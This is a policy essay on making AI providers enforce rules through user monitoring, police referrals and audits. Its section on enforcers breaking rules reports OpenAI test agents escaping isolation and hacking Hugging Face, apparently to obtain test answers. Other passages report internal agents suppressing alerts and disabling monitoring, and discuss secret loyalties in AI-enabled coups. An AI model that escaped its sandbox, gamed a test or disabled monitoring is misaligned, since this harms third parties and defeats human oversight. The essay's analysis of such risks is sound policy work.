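| Automated detection | Software, including classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known material | No action, or a flag |
| Human review | Trained staff, who read the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and earlier behaviour | Dismissal, a ban, or closer investigation |
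| Investigation | Staff using structured criteria, with outside expertise in hard cases | No referral, or a referral |
| Referral | OpenAI notifies the police of an "imminent and credible" risk to others | The police decide what to do |

Providers use human reviewers because software often misses intent and nuance. Someone who asks how a bomb works might be a novelist, a frightened neighbour or a bomber. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. Most cases involve only the company and the user, who can appeal against a ban.

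The statement does not list the structured criteria, so users can learn the general standard but not how OpenAI applies it. OpenAI may have omitted them deliberately, since a detailed list would help people avoid detection.

In some cases OpenAI tells a relative instead of the police. A parent can often do more to help than a police officer can, and cannot prosecute anyone. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's, sharing only the information they need to help. Since July 2026, OpenAI also alerts these parents if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

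On 30 October OpenAI also announced changes to the product. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and will be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. Limiting detail intrudes very little on privacy, because the software doesn't have to identify who is dangerous, but it also restricts historians and journalists. The new limits on weapons information for teenagers require more monitoring, because OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company.

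### What 200 referrals tell us

OpenAI said in the same announcement that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each referral concerned a different person, the company referred about one user in 4.5 million over the three months. Such a small share suggests that the criteria are still fairly narrow.

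The figure alone is not enough to judge the system. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give the countries involved, the number of referrals that led to arrests or charges, or any earlier total for comparison. It also did not separate threats against particular people from broader plots. The number of users who underwent human review but were not referred would be just as useful, because they lost some privacy too. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not said which figures it will contain.

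OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Investigators alleged that over two months he had talked to ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

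The Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Such replies can help show whether a message about killing someone was part of a story the user and the chatbot were writing together or a request for practical advice.

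The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have led to an innocent man being detained for nearly two months. We can't tell which from the arrest. The arrest is also weak evidence about the 200 referrals, because the dates imply that the farmer's detention began around 20 June, before the third quarter started.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if what it looks for is rare enough. In an invented example, 1,000 of a billion users are planning violence. The software catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Staff then review every flag, keep 90 per cent of the real cases and clear 99 per cent of the innocent ones.

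| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in a million |
| Flagged by software | 900 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Referred after review | 810 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 13 |

Without human review, the police would receive about a million false reports. Review would remove nearly all of them. At ten minutes per flag, this would take about 93 people working full-time for a year, which a large company could afford. But the police would still receive about twelve false reports for every true one. For most reports to be correct, reviewers would have to clear more than 99.9 per cent of the flagged innocent users while still recognising the dangerous ones.

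Human review also has limits that more staff would not remove. Reviewers cannot find the 100 planners whom the software missed, and in this example they wrongly clear another 90, as OpenAI's managers arguably did with Van Rootselaar. If reviewers lower their threshold for referral to catch those 90, they will refer more innocent people as well. They see only what the user typed, and somebody with a violent imagination may type much the same words as somebody planning violence. Review also exposes innocent users' conversations to a stranger, even when the reviewer clears them.

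Reviewers who lack context can mistake innocent content for abuse. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son for a doctor, at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse, and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, the New York Times reported in 2022.

The results are quite different for a delegation rule, because violations would be common. If 100 million of the billion users broke the rule, the same detector would correctly flag 90 million of them and wrongly flag 900,000 other users. About 99 per cent of the flags would be right, but the total would be more than three times the number of reports that American banks and other filers send FinCEN in a year. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take about 8,400 people working full-time for a year.

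In practice the detector would be much less accurate, since a provider often cannot tell from its logs who really made a decision. If it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the users who obeyed the rule, there would be another 90 million false flags, and half of all flags would be wrong. Reviewers could seldom correct these errors by rereading the conversation, so they would have to ask the business how it reached its decisions.

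### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, after months of public pressure over Tumbler Ridge. The bill would create a digital safety regulator, ban children under 16 from having social media accounts and set several requirements for AI chatbots.

Section 51, the most relevant to reporting, would require a chatbot service to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expressed suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. It would also require services to refer certain conversations, which critics say would expose users to police review. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that services would have to monitor every conversation to find the few that meet the test. This is hard to dispute in practice.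 Software could do nearly all of the monitoring, but it would still have to check every conversation to know which ones to interrupt.

In 2021 the Canadian government consulted on making online platforms search for illegal content and report it to the police quickly. Critics warned that platforms would report too much and become agents of law enforcement. A later bill, C-63, exempted private messages and did not require platforms to search for harmful content. When ministers considered extending that approach to chatbots in early 2026, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) warned that they risked reopening the same dispute, because chatbot conversations are much more like private messages than public posts.

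Others wanted faster and stronger action. Two weeks after the shooting, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argued in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) for bringing chatbots under online safety law immediately. After the government published the bill, the founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada called it an important first step whose success would depend on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). In November a paediatrician urged the government to pass it quickly, The Canadian Press reported in *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

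Critics on both sides complain that the bill leaves too much undecided. Cheng reports that academics and lawyers thought it had loopholes and would take effect too slowly. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objects that it leaves dozens of important issues to later regulations. For chatbots, those details could greatly affect the number of reports. A duty to refer specific threats against named people might produce a few hundred a year, while a duty to refer every worrying remark could produce millions.

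The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms will limit how far the bill can go. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement the justice minister presented to Parliament in October, lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect. A law that authorises a search may not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. The bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December, when *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) described Geist's testimony there.

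### What child abuse reports show

The United States already has a large reporting system for child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires an online provider that learns of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. NCMEC received about 20.5 million reports in 2024. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

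That is about 700 reports a day, whereas OpenAI made roughly two violence referrals a day in the following quarter. Governments asked OpenAI for user data only 794 times in those six months, and 146 of these were ordinary requests for the content of conversations. In the United States, police normally need a warrant to demand such content, but OpenAI can refer a violent user on its own judgement. So a state that relies on providers to volunteer information may learn things that it would have struggled to get a judge's permission to look for.

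Detection is unusually reliable for known abuse images. Software turns each image into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already identified as abuse. A match is strong evidence, and possessing the image is generally illegal whatever the owner meant to do with it. New images are harder to identify correctly, as the San Francisco father's case shows. Hash matching can't detect plans for violence or excessive delegation.

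American law requires providers to report what they find but expressly does not require them to search, though most large providers do. Whether they search voluntarily matters because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company opens a customer's file for its own reasons and finds evidence of a crime, the police can usually look at what the company saw without a warrant, but they need one to look at anything else.

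Two federal appeals court rulings show how easily the police or NCMEC can cross that line. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email and sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened all four. The court held that NCMEC was a government body or acted as one, and that the analyst had searched more than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images that no Google employee had opened. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. The court ruled the search unlawful because the officer learned more than the match had revealed. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases.

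Under *Wilson*, if a provider's employees read a flagged chatbot conversation before sending it to the police, the police can read the same text without a warrant. If software sends it with no human review, they may need a warrant to open it. Human review protects innocent users from some false reports, but it can also let the police read a conversation without a judge's approval.

A legal duty to search could cause a bigger problem for prosecutors. If Congress ordered providers to scan every conversation, a defendant could argue that the provider had searched on the government's behalf without a warrant or any suspicion. A court that agreed might exclude the evidence and anything the police found because of it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests that private railways conducted under federal rules as government searches. It still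 upheld the tests, because the rules served public safety and rail workers expected less privacy. Scanning the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people would be much harder to justify.

A mandate meant to catch more criminals could therefore help some of them escape conviction. The risk is smaller for a delegation limit with civil fines, because American courts usually exclude unlawfully obtained evidence only in criminal trials. But users would also have less protection, because the government could more easily use the results of a search that would have been unlawful in a criminal investigation.

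### Whether monitoring changes what people ask

People may avoid lawful subjects when they know someone could be reading what they write, which lawyers call a chilling effect. According to the *Epoch Times* article, Bill C-34 would discourage people from talking to chatbots about history, terrorism, crime and mental health. This is plausible, but the better evidence for chilling effects comes from state surveillance.

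In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, about American surveillance of the internet. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism and found that their readership suddenly dropped by roughly a fifth or more afterwards. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker also found fewer Google searches after the disclosures for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

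These studies cannot prove that fear caused the whole change, because interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. They also concern secret monitoring by a state, and a provider's announced policy might frighten people less. But people tell chatbots things they would never type into a search engine, so they may have more to hide. Total use of ChatGPT can grow while people avoid particular subjects, so its popularity is not evidence against a chilling effect.

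The loss could be serious for someone who wants help. A teenager with violent thoughts may describe them to a chatbot before telling any human. A teenager who expects a visit from the police may not tell the chatbot either, and then neither the chatbot nor the company can intervene.

If providers had to report delegation, a shop owner who feared being reported might stop asking for advice on prices or staff, even though a delegation limit is supposed to permit advice. Businesses with lawyers would find out what was allowed, but small ones would probably avoid anything close to the limit.

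### Is this lighter than state monitoring?

Defenders of provider reporting can reasonably reply that a company with narrow, published criteria and human reviewers intrudes less than a state that reads everyone's conversations. When the company does the reporting, the state learns about a few hundred people instead of hundreds of millions. The company can close an account but cannot arrest anyone, and it could lose customers if it abuses their trust. For threats to life, where a correct report may prevent a murder, many people would accept some scanning on these terms.

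The reply is strongest when the company chooses to search, reports only grave and specific dangers, and keeps no more data than it needs. Even then, software examines the messages of people who have done nothing wrong, and the state benefits from searches it could not easily have done itself. Users can leave, but if every large provider follows similar rules, they have few alternatives apart from open-weight models.

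The criteria can also widen. OpenAI made its criteria more flexible within months, for understandable reasons, and there will be pressure to widen them again after the next attack. An official who wanted to monitor a whole population would need a budget, staff and probably a new law, but once providers have built the software and hired the reviewers, adding another category to the search costs very little.

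This reply would be much weaker if the rule were a limit on delegation. Reports of violence can be few because planned violence is rare and serious, whereas delegation is common. The law could keep the number of reports down by requiring them only for very large users, but inspectors can already visit those users. If the law also required reports about small users, providers would be monitoring end users themselves and giving the state the information it had asked for.

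## Who holds the enforcing firms to account

A provider that reads conversations, closes accounts or decides what an agent may do has a kind of power that people normally expect governments to be accountable for. The proposal's fifth premise is that regulators can control this power because they can watch a handful of firms much more closely than they could watch the users.

### Why a few firms should be easier to oversee

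An agency with 200 inspectors could assign 20 to each of ten large providers, but if it had to cover a million small firms, each inspector would be responsible for 5,000. American regulators already station inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants and the largest banks, which they could not do for every shop.

Large firms also have to disclose more. Under California's SB 53, the biggest AI developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state an assessment of the risk from models they use internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. One such report could serve several regulators. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for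 financial regulation.

A large company can pay a large fine, as Facebook did in 2019, and it has identifiable people in charge. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) named chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI companies. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation, as well as damages and OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct.

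Van Loo gives two further reasons for optimism about enforcer-firms. Agencies already regulate them for other purposes, so nobody has to build a new oversight system. The firms also often sell directly to the public, which may make them more responsive to public anger than an accountant whose only clients are companies. But he considers the method too new for firm conclusions.

### California's first year of SB 53

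California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says California still needs better ways to assess models and more information about serious incidents.

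By September 2026, twelve developers worldwide had public safety frameworks, some of which predated SB 53. But it is hard to tell when a company has changed its promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and checked each change against the company's own account of the revision.

Companies did not clearly disclose 64 per cent of the material changes. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a vague mention of the general subject counts as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly disclose 70 per cent of these, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. An AI model did the first round of classification and no second person checked it independently, though repeated runs of the model mostly agreed.

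SB 53 requires a company to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify the change, but not to list everything it changed. Zhu recommends requiring such a list. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies showing changes to its main safety policy. For its Frontier Compliance Framework, it published a list of changes but withdrew the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list.

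Outsiders have even more trouble checking whether a company keeps its promises. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly describes what the law provides as "disclosure of intentions". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

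Whistleblowers could make up for some of this. SB 53 forbids retaliation against them and requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports, according to the National Law Review. But legislators narrowed the group of protected people shortly before they passed the bill, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

An early dispute showed how hard it can be to prove a violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". A company that writes its own rules can word them vaguely, which leaves it well placed to interpret them in its own favor.

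The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but no penalty appears to have become public by early December 2026. The largest companies probably have more to fear from bad publicity, since $1 million is 0.005 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion.

California has begun to respond to these weaknesses. In September it passed SB 813, which lets the state certify independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Governor Gavin Newsom then asked for stronger proposals in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The resulting recommendations include state safety standards, compulsory outside testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to his office's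 summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature has not yet acted on them.

### European fines and the White House deadlines

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

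The Commission has not yet used these powers against a leading provider. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg story that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the first big case may depend on whether the Act applies.

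The US government relies on voluntary commitments from the firms. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

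*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of that month, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due. These auditors may also have the same weakness as the one Facebook hired in 2012, because the company being audited could replace them.

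| System | Who checks the companies | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general, usually after a tip or press report | $1 million per violation | No public penalty |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, which can test models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sales | Investigations planned |
| White House Accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | None | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

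All three systems mainly address dangerous models. A provider could comply with them while wrongly banning thousands of customers or reporting innocent people to the police. If providers enforced a limit on delegation, their treatment of users would also need oversight.

### When the enforcer breaks the rules

Providers can cause the kind of harm that regulators want them to prevent. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

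About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The state said it fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Behaviour during an evaluation mostly falls outside the definition, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

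OpenAI announced the incident anyway and invited outsiders to investigate. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Theirs was the only outside investigation, and OpenAI set its limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They note that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

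California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

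The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so 80 violations would cost them $400,000 together. If the court counted every misled customer as a violation, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which may matter more than the fines.

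Defenders of chokepoint enforcement can fairly call this case a success. Less than four months after OpenAI announced the break-in, the state had investigated, issued a subpoena and sued. It could not have done that so quickly against 700 separate hackers, many of them abroad. But the investigation began because OpenAI chose to disclose the break-in, and if the 80 incidents in the complaint are accurate, the company had kept quiet about most of the others.

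The case is also a warning for a limit on delegation. AI companies are among the heaviest delegators because they use agents to write code and run experiments. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that such internal use gets little outside oversight. They list what companies should disclose about it, including how they use the models and what safeguards they have. In October OpenAI reported that some of its internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A provider in that position could hardly be the only judge of whether its staff, let alone its customers, were keeping humans in charge. The limit would have to apply to providers' own work, and somebody else would have to check it.

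### Bans, costs and incumbents

A provider can also use its position for its own benefit. It might ban a customer who is expensive to check, or treat a rival's product more strictly than its own. A software company that builds on a provider's model is especially vulnerable, because the provider can see how well the company's product is doing and may compete with it.

Someone who loses an account can usually appeal only to the company that closed it. Google refused to restore the San Francisco father's account even after the police cleared him. Courts seldom step in, partly because a provider's terms of service often let it close accounts at its discretion.

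The common reply that a banned customer can go elsewhere is reasonable while several good providers compete and don't share lists of banned users. It is much weaker if the law encourages them to share such lists, as a weekly cap on each person's agent use might, because one provider's mistaken ban would then follow the customer to all the others.

Compliance costs may reduce the number of competitors. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that within a week of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation taking effect in May 2018, websites had cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used for EU visitors by 15 per cent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. Both the cut in suppliers and the rise in concentration had disappeared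 by the end of the year. A similar effect could last longer in AI, because a new provider needs far more capital than a company that sells website analytics.

Besides exempting small providers from expensive duties, lawmakers could forbid all providers from using information collected for enforcement elsewhere in their business. They could also require providers to apply the same restrictions to their own products as to their customers' products.

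### Pressure without a law

Officials who cannot ban something may be able to persuade a private company to stop it, as Operation Choke Point showed with banks. The US Supreme Court considered a similar case in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had privately offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, which allows officials to try to persuade a company but not to threaten it to punish views they dislike.

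The decision gives AI providers and their customers some protection, but it is hard to use. The NRA waited six years for the ruling, and in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying damages. A customer must also find out about the pressure and show that it caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who blamed officials for the removal of their posts, because the platforms might have removed the posts anyway. A shop that lost access to an AI agent after an official privately pressured the provider would have the same difficulty.

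Companies sometimes resist government demands. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a parallel risk designation.

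An independent provider can therefore act as a check on the state, an advantage a government monitoring system would lack. But Anthropic risked losing much business by refusing, and its rival OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the department. The government's threats would also be stronger if providers needed its approval to operate, so a licensing law could discourage the next company from refusing.

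In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography after their models found weaknesses in it. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. Publishing a way to break common encryption could do enormous damage, so the agency had good reason to ask. But an informal request like this has no published legal basis, time limit or route of appeal, and outsiders learned of this one from a newspaper.

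One remedy is to require officials to put such requests in writing and publish them, after a delay where secrecy is necessary. A minister could still make a phone call, but it would be riskier, because an official who kept no record would be breaking a clear rule, and a company that wanted to resist could insist on a written request.

### Power over everyone who depends on the firms

The most serious worry is that whoever controls the providers could use AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that people who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove that obstacle. The paper describes three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust.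 A small group could keep the most powerful AI capabilities to itself and use them for planning, hacking or weapons development.

Chokepoint enforcement is most directly relevant to the last danger. An access duty lets somebody decide who may use the strongest models, as the Trump administration did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A government could misuse that power to give its friends access and deny it to journalists, opposition parties or an uncooperative state. An emergency shutdown power like the one now proposed in California carries a similar risk. If hospitals and tax offices depended on a provider, whoever held the power would gain a lot of leverage by threatening to switch the provider off.

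One good reply is that a few companies already control the leading models, so leaving them unregulated would also concentrate power in their executives' hands. Another is that regulation can reduce the danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* itself recommends that companies and governments adopt rules against AI systems helping with coups, have experts search models for secret loyalties, and share powerful abilities among several parties so that no single group controls them.

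A limit on delegation could help in the same way. If the law required human officers to approve arrests or military orders, a would-be dictator would still need people who might refuse. But a government that planned to seize power would be unlikely to enforce the limit against itself, and it could order providers to make an exception. Courts and the legislature would need an independent way to learn of such an order, for example a law requiring providers to report any government exemption to both of them.

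Different duties give officials different amounts of power. A product duty, such as a rule that every agent must ask before dismissing an employee, is hard to aim at an opponent because it applies to everyone. Access duties that let officials approve customers one at a time are easy to abuse, and so are reporting duties that give them a stream of reports about named users. Product duties are therefore safer, though officials could still abuse them by dictating what the model may say.

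### Three designs compared

Two of the three designs a legislature could choose involve monitoring users. In the third, providers build limits into their products and outside auditors check them.

| | State monitoring of users | Provider monitoring with reports to the state | Product duties with outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees user data? | Officials, potentially for everyone | The provider's software for everyone, its staff for flagged users, and officials for reported users | Auditors, at most for a small sample |
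| Who decides whether a user broke the rule? | An official, then a court | The provider first, then an official | Nobody. The regulator judges the provider's product |
| Who can appeal? | The user, to a court | The user, to the provider over a ban, and to a court only if the state acts | The provider, to a court. Users can complain if the product blocks lawful work |
| What could a bad government gain? | Records of what everyone does | Reports on chosen people, and a search it can widen | Influence over what products allow |

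State monitoring intrudes most on privacy, but constitutional rights apply directly to the state, so a user accused by the state can challenge the search and the penalty in court. Provider monitoring exposes fewer people to the state but gives users weaker rights against the provider's first decision.

Product duties require far fewer decisions about individuals, so there are fewer to get wrong. Their main weakness is that they catch less, because an approval step cannot make people read what they approve. Inspectors would have to look for unread approvals during ordinary inspections of banks, large employers and public bodies.

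### Which safeguards would help

A legislature that wanted provider monitoring despite these problems could surround it with safeguards. Some of them would improve product duties too.

Requiring a warrant for user data doesn't cover reports that providers make voluntarily or under a legal duty. Lawmakers could close this gap by letting the provider tell a regulator only that a certain account appears to have broken the rule, and requiring a judge's approval before anyone sees the prompts. This would work well for a limit on delegation, where a delay of a few days rarely matters, but much less well for threats of violence. The law would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and a judge could review those cases afterwards.

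Purpose limits restrict what the state may do with information once a system exists. Germany's motorway toll system records the movements of lorries, but the toll law forbids the authorities to use or seize the data for any other purpose, even to investigate a murder. In the United States, written limits did not prevent misuse of a foreign intelligence database. According to a court opinion made public in 2023, the FBI had improperly searched it about 278,000 times, including for people involved in protests and for donors to a political campaign. Reviews of the search records uncovered the misuse, which is why a purpose limit needs somebody to check the logs as well as a clear prohibition.

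Notice and appeal matter most to people whom a provider has wrongly banned or reported. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account, and to handle complaints free of charge and not by software alone. A similar rule for AI providers would cost little compared with what a business loses when its account is closed. A regulator could usually tell a shop owner at once that the shop had been reported for delegating too many decisions to AI, and let the owner explain. The shop would have little to hide or move, whereas a money launderer who learned of a bank's report could move the money.

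Published error rates would show whether a monitoring system mostly flags innocent people. Suppose auditors followed up a random sample of 1,000 referrals and found that 920 concerned people who had planned no violence. They could be reasonably confident that the true share of all referrals was between 90 and 94 per cent. Missed cases are much harder to measure. In the earlier example, the software overlooked 100 dangerous people among a billion users, so auditors would have to investigate about ten million unflagged users to expect to find one. Providers could therefore publish false alarm rates fairly accurately, but their claims about how many attackers they catch would deserve suspicion.

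Auditors also need adequate resources. Goyal and colleagues used three simulated audits to test how much it helps to have computing power, data from queries to a model, and access to the model's internal workings.

| What the auditor looked for | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment of two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More data and computing power |
| A developer passing off the answer to a different input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal workings |
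| Lies by a chatbot | Four large language models | The first level of internal access, with modest gains from data and computing power |

When auditors looked for kinds of lies they had not trained on, extra computing power still improved the results, but deeper access sometimes did not. In some audits, more of one resource could make up for less of another, so a company that wanted to protect its trade secrets might offer more data instead of more access. Most of the models were tiny compared with commercial models, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to them.

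The results suggest that product duties would be comparatively easy to audit. An auditor could open ordinary accounts, ask an agent a few thousand times to dismiss a fictional employee, and count how often it waited for approval. This requires no access to the model's internals or to real customers' data, though the auditor would need deeper access if the provider might recognise the test accounts and treat them differently. The auditor must also be free to choose the questions. The Hugging Face investigation was limited to seven agreed questions and the company could remove material, and no amount of data would have made up for those restrictions.

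An expiry date forces the legislature to decide again whether a power is worth keeping. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave investigators broad access to business records under a section that would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Congress renewed it several times with little change. Then the Snowden disclosures showed that the government had used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. An approaching deadline in 2015 helped reformers end that programme, and the expanded power lapsed in 2020. An expiry date is a slow safeguard, and lawmakers can vote to extend almost anything after an attack. It works better if they have fresh evidence when they vote, so a law on provider monitoring might lapse after three years unless an independent body had published the monitoring's error rates, its costs and the number of violations it had stopped.
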